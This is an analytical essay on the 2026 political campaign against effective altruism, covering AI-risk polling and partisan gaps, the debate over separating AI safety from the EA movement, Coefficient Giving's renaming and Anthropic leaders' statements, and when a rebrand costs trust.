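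Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit, said at the movement's New York conference in October that it was based on values, not identity. Many members probably see it that way, but Ahmed met people who liked the community more than its ideas. The movement has no official spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, thinks this is a good thing, but he conceded that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". This leaves opponents free to describe the movement in their own terms.

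### Whether the attacks worked

In the most quoted figure, from a *Politico* poll of more than 2,000 adults, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 17% thought this was almost certain and 22% saw a very small risk or none. Only 26% thought AI leaders were issuing warnings as a marketing stunt, and 48% wanted to pause development.

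This poll is evidence that most of the public was already worried about AI when the administration began its campaign. Forlini cites it as a sign that fear has grown since then, but it can't show that, because *Politico* published it on 16 September, two days after Trump's posts, and most people had probably answered before they could have heard about them.

Later polls also found that the public was worried about AI, despite the campaign. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

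It is harder to say whether it reduced the worry at all. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, and the October figure was seven points lower, at 64%. But different pollsters ran the two surveys, and differences in their samples and answer choices could easily account for the gap.

The attacks most likely persuaded Republicans, if anyone, so the gap between the parties may be a better measure of their effect than the totals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides a baseline, because it appeared by about the time the campaign began. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The gap between liberals and conservatives had therefore opened before Trump called the danger a hoax. YouGov's *Many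 Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) has the first figures by party from after his posts.

| Poll in 2026 | View | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 9–11 May | AI is moving too fast | 77% of Democrats | 68% of Republicans | 9 points |
| YouGov, by mid-September | Worried that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 points |
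| *Politico*, published 16 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 points |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 points |

The last gap is the widest and the only one measured after the attacks. This would fit with Trump having persuaded some Republicans, but each poll asked a different question. People who think AI is moving a bit too fast may not call its risks "very serious", and Republicans may just have been less likely to choose the strongest answer. Pollsters could settle this by repeating the May question and comparing the answers by party.

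Even a real change among Republicans would not show that the words "effective altruism" had caused it. Trump also called the fears a hoax and warned about China, and his supporters often follow him on subjects they haven't thought much about. In a 2003 study, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen found that students judged a welfare policy mainly by which party they were told supported it, even when its contents clashed with their usual views. A label can have this effect only if people know which side it belongs to. Since so few Americans knew of effective altruism in 2025, many must have learned in September 2026 only that the president's officials were against it, which may have made Democrats like it better.

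Some Republican candidates evidently didn't expect the attacks to help them. Hashim and colleagues reported that Mike Rogers, who was running for the Senate in Michigan, said "we must slow down development of AI", and that a campaign group funded by Trump was attacking a Colorado Democrat for supporting data centers. An earlier attack by the industry may have backfired. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York legislator, had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, he was far from the front of a crowded field, and the attack boosted his campaign.

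The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, *Transformer*, which has argued for regulation, judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favouring safety had done well. But it also concluded that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That fits a September poll in which AI ranked 22nd among voters' most important issues.

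The groups' results are therefore weak evidence of whether attacks on effective altruism worked. Campaign groups choose whom to support, often after seeing who is likely to win. If a group backs twenty candidates and sixteen of them are in safe seats, it can announce sixteen victories even if its advertisements had no effect. A national swing to the Democrats would also have improved the win rate of any group that backed more Democrats than its rivals did, regardless of the candidates' views on AI.

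Researchers could measure the effect of the effective altruism label with an experiment. They could describe the same AI law to several thousand people, telling a random third that effective altruists support it, another third that Trump opposes it, and the rest neither. If the first group liked the law about as much as the last, the label would have had little effect on ordinary voters, and advocates could worry less about it. Researchers would still need to repeat the experiment with congressional staff, who are more likely to have heard of effective altruism and who help write the laws.

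## Whether AI safety should separate from effective altruism

The attacks of September 2026 gave people in AI safety a new reason to want some distance from effective altruism. Effective altruists had already been discussing a separation for at least three years, and many wanted it because they feared that AI would crowd out everything else in their movement. People who propose a separation usually mean separate names, clubs and conferences. Few propose separate donors, which would be much harder.

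### The debate of 2023

In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Barnes (2023) asked whether effective altruists should keep enlarging the field of AI safety or let it become distinct from their movement. He was very unsure, but he preferred that the two grow in different directions until effective altruism was about as close to AI safety as it is to global health.

Global health is only fairly loosely tied to effective altruism. One commenter pointed out that effective altruists spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, while total development assistance for health was nearly $70 billion, which puts the movement's share at about 0.6%. Someone in global health who tires of hearing about AI at EA conferences could therefore leave the movement with little disruption and find plenty of colleagues elsewhere. AI safety, by contrast, developed largely inside the movement.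 On the funder bulletin's figures for 2026, donors with ties to effective altruism or neighbouring communities still supply roughly 85% of the field's philanthropic money, so a non-profit AI safety laboratory that cut itself off from them might have to close.

The best-known argument for separation came from MacAskill, in a comment that another user copied into the discussion under Barnes's post. He thought AI safety was now big enough to have its own movement, which would let effective altruism go back to asking how to do the most good and offering several answers instead of one increasingly common one. He wanted much more money and effort to go into AI safety, but he was "pretty worried" that it would end up taking over effective altruism. If AI progress slowed, or the case for worrying about AI turned out to be wrong in some important way, he thought the world would still need people good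 at comparing causes.

MacAskill also worried about what local groups count. An organiser can easily report how many new AI safety researchers her group has produced, but not how many members have thought hard about the world's problems and reached their own conclusions. If she persuades five students to apply for an AI safety fellowship and helps a sixth realise he would do more good working on vaccines, she can show a funder five successes, but the sixth may not show up at all. After a few years, she will probably spend less time on students like the sixth. MacAskill had felt some of this pressure himself, including pressure to give high estimates of the risk from AI.

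People who worked on other causes described how it felt to be outnumbered. Nick Laing, whose experience was all in global health, asked the organisers of a conference in Boston whether it was worth applying. They expected about 10% of attendees to focus on global health and hoped to give it about 15% of the programme. He worked out that this meant 100 to 150 people, which was enough for him, but he would have had doubts about going if there had been half as many. Another commenter thought the imbalance was self-reinforcing, because newcomers who see a forum full of posts about AI conclude that the movement is about AI, and those who care about something else don't stay. The commenter also thought that people who need a job switch to AI because that is where the money is, whether or not the arguments have convinced them.

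Nobody in the discussion had figures on how many people had left for these reasons, though one commenter suggested checking whether people in global health had become less likely to return to conferences. The 2024 EA Survey is somewhat reassuring, since respondents rated global health about as highly as AI risk. But the most engaged members, who run the groups and speak at the conferences, leaned towards AI.

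Michael Plant thought the separation would happen by itself. He compared effective altruism to a university, where people work out what they want to do and then leave to do it. A university still matters after its students graduate, because new ones arrive. On this view, AI safety researchers will gradually leave as their field acquires its own institutions. They could still visit, as graduates can, which answers the objection that it would be perverse to expel anyone who had chosen AI safety on effective altruist grounds.

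### What AI safety would gain

AI safety might find more supporters if people didn't have to come across effective altruism first. In the same discussion, David Nash recalled meeting someone at EA Global in London who had already finished an AI safety fellowship but hadn't realised that people at the conference would be talking about AI safety. They had come only because somebody suggested it. Nash guessed that many people interested in dangerous technologies would have become involved sooner if they had seen a movement with its own name.

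Many people in AI safety could leave effective altruism without changing their ethics. David Manheim wrote that, in his experience, many supposed effective altruists in AI safety didn't accept the movement's impartiality between causes or its concern for an ever wider range of beings. They were trying to stop a threat they expected soon, much as public health officials try to stop a pandemic. Laing added that effective altruists tended to support technical research and quiet policy work, and might be holding back allies they understood less well, such as AI ethicists and campaigners for a pause. He admitted that this was speculation, though it fits the preference for inside strategies.

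A newer argument for separation is political. Forlini reports a worry that attacks on effective altruism could destroy the common ground on AI rules that Democrats and Republicans were quietly starting to find. If a law's supporters had no ties to the movement, the law's opponents would have one less way to attack it.

But a separate name isn't enough to achieve that. Humans First doesn't mention effective altruism in its name and recruits among Trump's supporters, yet Sacks still attacked it by promoting an article that said effective altruists had infiltrated the right. The critics looked at who was involved and who provided the money. Williams at least wants different people to lead, which would meet this criticism. But a campaign run by newcomers would still need researchers who understand AI models, and for now it would find many of them in organisations that EA donors fund.

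### The fear of losing the purpose

*The soul of EA is in trouble*, a 2025 essay, describes a "tidal wave" of people who, without waiting for a formal separation, have stopped calling themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Its author doesn't think everyone should advertise the movement, and accepts that the name's baggage makes broad alliances harder, but objects to people who go further and disparage it. The author argues that this weakens their own arguments, because anyone clever enough to be worth persuading can trace these people's ideas about AI back to effective altruism.

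The main fear in the essay is that people who stop talking about doing the most good will eventually stop trying to do it. The example given is a retreat for about 25 people, held by a local group that had replaced its effective altruist name with a neutral one. Based on retreats before 2023, the author would have expected about 70% of them, or 17 or 18 people, to be vegetarian, but only three or four were. When somebody gave a short talk about earning money to donate it, a few listeners asked the sort of question an outsider might ask, and a few were mildly offended.

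The retreat is a good illustration but poor evidence, because the author admits to fictionalising it. The essay's other example is more worrying for AI safety. BlueDot Impact's summary reading on the risks of AI covered copyright, discrimination and faulty self-driving cars before catastrophe, and the author had more than once met people who finished the course without seeming to know that anyone feared an existential risk. A course that avoids the movement's moral language can attract more people but still fail to tell them what the organisers are worried about.

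One commenter on the essay described three ways an organisation might lose its purpose while gaining influence. It may keep putting off using its influence because there is always more to gain. Its values may shift a little with each outsider it hires, until the staff who cared most about extinction notice and leave, which makes the next shift easier. Or its staff may keep seeking status, as people do. Trying to reduce existential risk earns respect among effective altruists, but in Washington a fashionable report on competition with China may earn more. The commenter guessed that the third was the most common but had no data.

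Effective altruists may not be very good at guarding against this either. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026) argues that there is serious reason to worry that the movement has become more ideological and less interested in the truth, and criticises the Centre for Effective Altruism for concentrating on growth. If hbesceli is right, an AI safety organisation that stays close to effective altruism to benefit from its self-criticism may benefit less than it hoped.

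### MacAskill's third way

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) thought that AI safety had more or less become the separate movement he had called for two years earlier, and that effective altruism was in danger of withering. He kept encountering two attitudes toward effective altruism. Some people, especially in AI safety, thought it had done its job by pointing out the importance of AI and could now fade away. Others wanted it to return to global health, farmed animals and effective giving.

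He proposed a third course, in which effective altruists would help the world handle the arrival of AGI by working on questions mostly outside AI safety. One is AI welfare, or whether AI systems can be harmed and what people would then owe them. Others are what character an AI should have, how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, how AI might distort public debate, and who should govern space. He thought these subjects together were at least as important as technical alignment and preventing engineered pandemics.

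MacAskill gave rough figures for how far the movement should shift:

| Part of the movement | Share for the new direction |
|---|---|
| Introductory courses | 30% or more on causes beyond the established ones |
| Public debate online | About 50% on the transition to a world with AGI |
| People's main work | About 15% on the newer causes, rising to 30% or more |

MacAskill's argument relies on neglectedness. Fellowships like MATS already train people for AI safety, and he estimated that a new technical safety researcher could start on about $1 million a year at some companies, including shares. Almost nobody trains people to think about the political rights of AIs. An additional person could therefore make more difference in that area, at least once organisations exist to employ them. MacAskill conceded that few existed yet, and compared the situation to AI safety in about 2014.

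He applied the same reasoning to students, because university AI safety groups were replacing effective altruism groups. A member who is 20 in 2025 and takes three years to become useful would start contributing to AI safety in 2028. If AGI arrives before then, she is too late to help align it, but people may still be arguing about AI rights or the distribution of power long afterwards. If AGI arrives much later, she has time for either. The best objection he had heard was that AI safety was growing quickly and a student group could benefit from that growth only if it had "AI safety" in its name. He took this seriously and suggested that universities should have both kinds of group where possible, with some shared events.

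That was close to the position in *Why EA community building*, a 2023 post from the Centre for Effective Altruism's groups team. AI safety groups attract people who wouldn't go to a discussion about how to do the most good, and some organisers suit one kind of group better than the other. The post also treats effective altruism as insurance. If the risks from AI don't appear as people expect, a network of people committed to something more general will be useful.

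MacAskill also wanted to keep the tie because he thought effective altruists were much more valuable to AI safety than other technical researchers. He quoted a list of thirteen influential people who had written on the EA Forum and were at least "EA-adjacent", including Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Cotra and Beth Barnes, who founded METR. He also cited Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, on how much it helps collaborators to share an intellectual background. Shlegeris's point is plausible, since people who agree on the basic problem can skip a lot of explanation. The list is weaker evidence, because for years most people entered the field through effective altruism or the rationalist community. Having posted on the forum is also a very loose test, which some of the movement's critics would probably pass.

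The proposal doesn't quite resolve the 2023 complaint, because someone who felt crowded out by AI safety might feel just as crowded out by AI welfare and space governance. Laing, who had raised that complaint, still liked the idea. But he objected that MacAskill judged the movement too much by its new ideas and not enough by what its members did, such as campaigning against lead poisoning or raising $310 million for GiveWell from donors other than Open Philanthropy. MacAskill answered that movements tend to get stuck on old priorities, as environmentalists did when they opposed nuclear power, and that a movement committed to doing the *most* good must avoid this.

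### Coefficient Giving and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Some people saw this as another retreat from effective altruism, but the old name hadn't mentioned the movement either, and the new one contains the word "efficient". Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives other reasons. Outsiders thought Open Philanthropy was another name for Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, although it increasingly worked with other donors. People also confused it with better-known organisations. And "open" had partly referred to an unusual degree of transparency, which had included publishing notes of nearly every conversation with an expert. The staff had given up that degree of transparency as the organisation grew.

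The organisation's leaders discussed a new name in February 2025 and showed it to staff in October, so Sacks's remarks about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November can't have prompted the change. The leaders may still have welcomed some distance from effective altruism after FTX embarrassed the movement. Neither the announcement nor the accompanying essay, Coefficient Giving (2025), uses the words "effective altruism", although the essay explains the movement's standard test of importance, neglectedness and tractability and credits the organisation with jump-starting AI safety from 2015.

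The largest practical change was that Coefficient turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join, with a public list of those who agree to be named. If enough donors join, the organisation will depend less on one couple. Its mission, its methods and its partnership with Good Ventures stayed the same, and journalists still linked it to effective altruism. Ten months later, Scribner described it as "an EA-linked organization now known as Coefficient Giving".

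Anthropic's leaders have gone further, in statements that Curi and Caputo collected. On effective altruism, Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early and helps write the principles for its model Claude, said it was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member of the movement.

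Critics find this evasive because Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky and Anthropic took early money from Moskovitz and Tallinn. Shultz writes that some of the company's newly rich employees are effective altruists "hiding in plain sight".

The statements could still all be true. A woman can marry an effective altruist and take money from several others without becoming one, and a company with thousands of employees may well have no common view about charity. Employees also can't rebut Shultz's phrase by denying that they are effective altruists, because it fits those who deny it as well as those who say nothing. But the denials answer a question few critics care about. Effective altruism has no membership list to settle who belongs, and hearing that Anthropic's president dislikes the label tells a reader very little about whether the movement's ideas and donors shaped the company. The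 Amodeis would tell readers more by saying which of the movement's ideas they once accepted, which they still accept, and what changed their minds about the others.

### How the movement's own bodies responded

In September 2026, Geoffrey Miller, a conservative effective altruist who also belongs to Humans First, asked why nobody was fighting back against attacks on effective altruism. In the EA Forum discussion *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, he called the attacks the most serious public relations crisis in the movement's history and asked whether the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving were neglecting the problem. The Centre's media relations manager replied that her team was taking the situation seriously and invited him to write to her to learn more about what it was doing.

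Others doubted that it was such a crisis. One forum user found that visits to the movement's Wikipedia page had surged less than after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and much less than after FTX collapsed. The surge had also begun to subside. Miller objected, probably correctly, that people who enjoy insults on social media don't look things up in an encyclopedia first. Page views measure how many people became curious about the movement, but not how many came to dislike it.

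Several people wanted the movement to say nothing. They argued that Trump might turn to something else the next week, that a reply might provoke more attacks, and that good work would restore the movement's reputation in time. That advice suits a malaria charity, whose results don't depend on what Republican voters think of effective altruism. It suits AI safety less well, because a campaigner who needs a senator's vote this year can't wait for the movement's reputation to recover.

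A commenter who thought the movement needed to explain itself better estimated that the Centre had spent $0.8–0.9 million on marketing and communications in 2025, or about 4% of its budget. 80,000 Hours had been spending $2–3 million a year on marketing, or 11–16% of its budget. The commenter wanted the Centre to spend 10–15%, or $2–3 million, and to take most of it from events. He said the Centre had told him it lacked suitable people rather than money, since few applicants both understood effective altruism thoroughly and knew how to talk to the press, but he suspected it was being too choosy.

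They also disagreed about whom to address. One commenter described Trump's movement as the opposite of everything effective altruists stood for, and Miller replied that such talk would make enemies of the 77 million people who voted for Trump. Someone wrote a "Declaration of Effective Americanism" to show that the two ideas were compatible, and Miller signed it. Another commenter suspected, without offering evidence, that some leaders were secretly pleased because Trump's hostility would attract young people on the left.

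The movement's public defenders did keep the name. In October, Peter Singer, the philosopher and animal rights advocate who helped launch the movement, published a reply titled *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He contrasted Trump's approval rating of minus 26 with the majority support for effective altruism among people familiar with its ideas. But those people are a small and unusual group, and comparing the movement's popularity with the president's is likely to confirm Republicans' suspicion that it opposes them.

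Zachary Robinson of the Centre took a milder approach in an interview with the news agency AFP, published by eNCA in November. He said that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" that people could honestly misunderstand them, and that it could explain them better. He saw the attention since the summer as a chance to open up, and pointed to attendance at the October conference in New York as a sign of recovery. MacAskill had recommended something similar a year before the attacks. He thought that after FTX the movement had developed a "PR mentality", asking what would be good for its brand instead of what was true and important, and that this had only made it dull. He expected effective altruists to be controversial whatever they did, so he wanted experienced ones to admit their affiliation and argue for what they believed.

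The events of September partly support this, since years of caution didn't protect the movement. But greater openness may harm other people. One commenter in Miller's discussion recalled that the campaign had mostly begun as an attack on METR, whose staff need AI companies and officials to see them as neutral. Another still wanted to do good effectively but had come to feel that the label was a liability, like "membership to a club that I don't really want to be a part of".

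### When a new name works and when it costs trust

A new name can work on people who don't know the old one. Very few Americans had heard of effective altruism before 2026, and a student who sees a poster for an AI safety course will judge the course by what's on the poster. A new name hardly works on opponents and journalists, who look up the donors and the founders' previous jobs. Daniela Amodei still appeared in the memo that circulated in the White House a year after her remark to *Wired*.

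A new name may still change the organisation eventually, because it changes who joins. Suppose a group of 40 effective altruists takes a neutral name. Each year a quarter of its members leave and are replaced by new people, one in five of whom is an effective altruist. The group would have 32 effective altruists after one year, 21 or 22 after three, and about 16 after five. Critics who said in the first year that only the name had changed would have been nearly right. By the fifth year most members would not be effective altruists, though the donors might be the same. People who want a wider coalition hope for this change, which *The soul of EA is in trouble* warns against.

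Leaving the name out of a leaflet therefore needn't deceive anyone, but it becomes a problem when somebody asks a direct question. For example, a legislator might ask a think tank director who is testifying for an AI law whether effective altruists are behind it. If Coefficient Giving pays for 60% of the think tank's budget, "I'm not an effective altruist" may be true, but the legislator will take it to mean that the movement has no part in the think tank's work. If a reporter later finds the grant, the legislator will wonder what else the director left out and may start to doubt the technical evidence too. If the director instead mentions the grant at once, names the staff who came from the movement and explains who decides what the think tank publishes, an opponent can use the answer for an unpleasant headline that day but will have nothing to expose later.

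Someone who has changed her mind about effective altruism faces a harder case, because others can't easily tell a sincere break from a convenient one. She can make it more believable by giving a reason that would have applied before the label became unpopular, or by giving up something, such as a grant or a board seat. Staff who disown the movement while still holding its views offend the colleagues and donors who know them best, and critics can make more of the denial than of the original connection.
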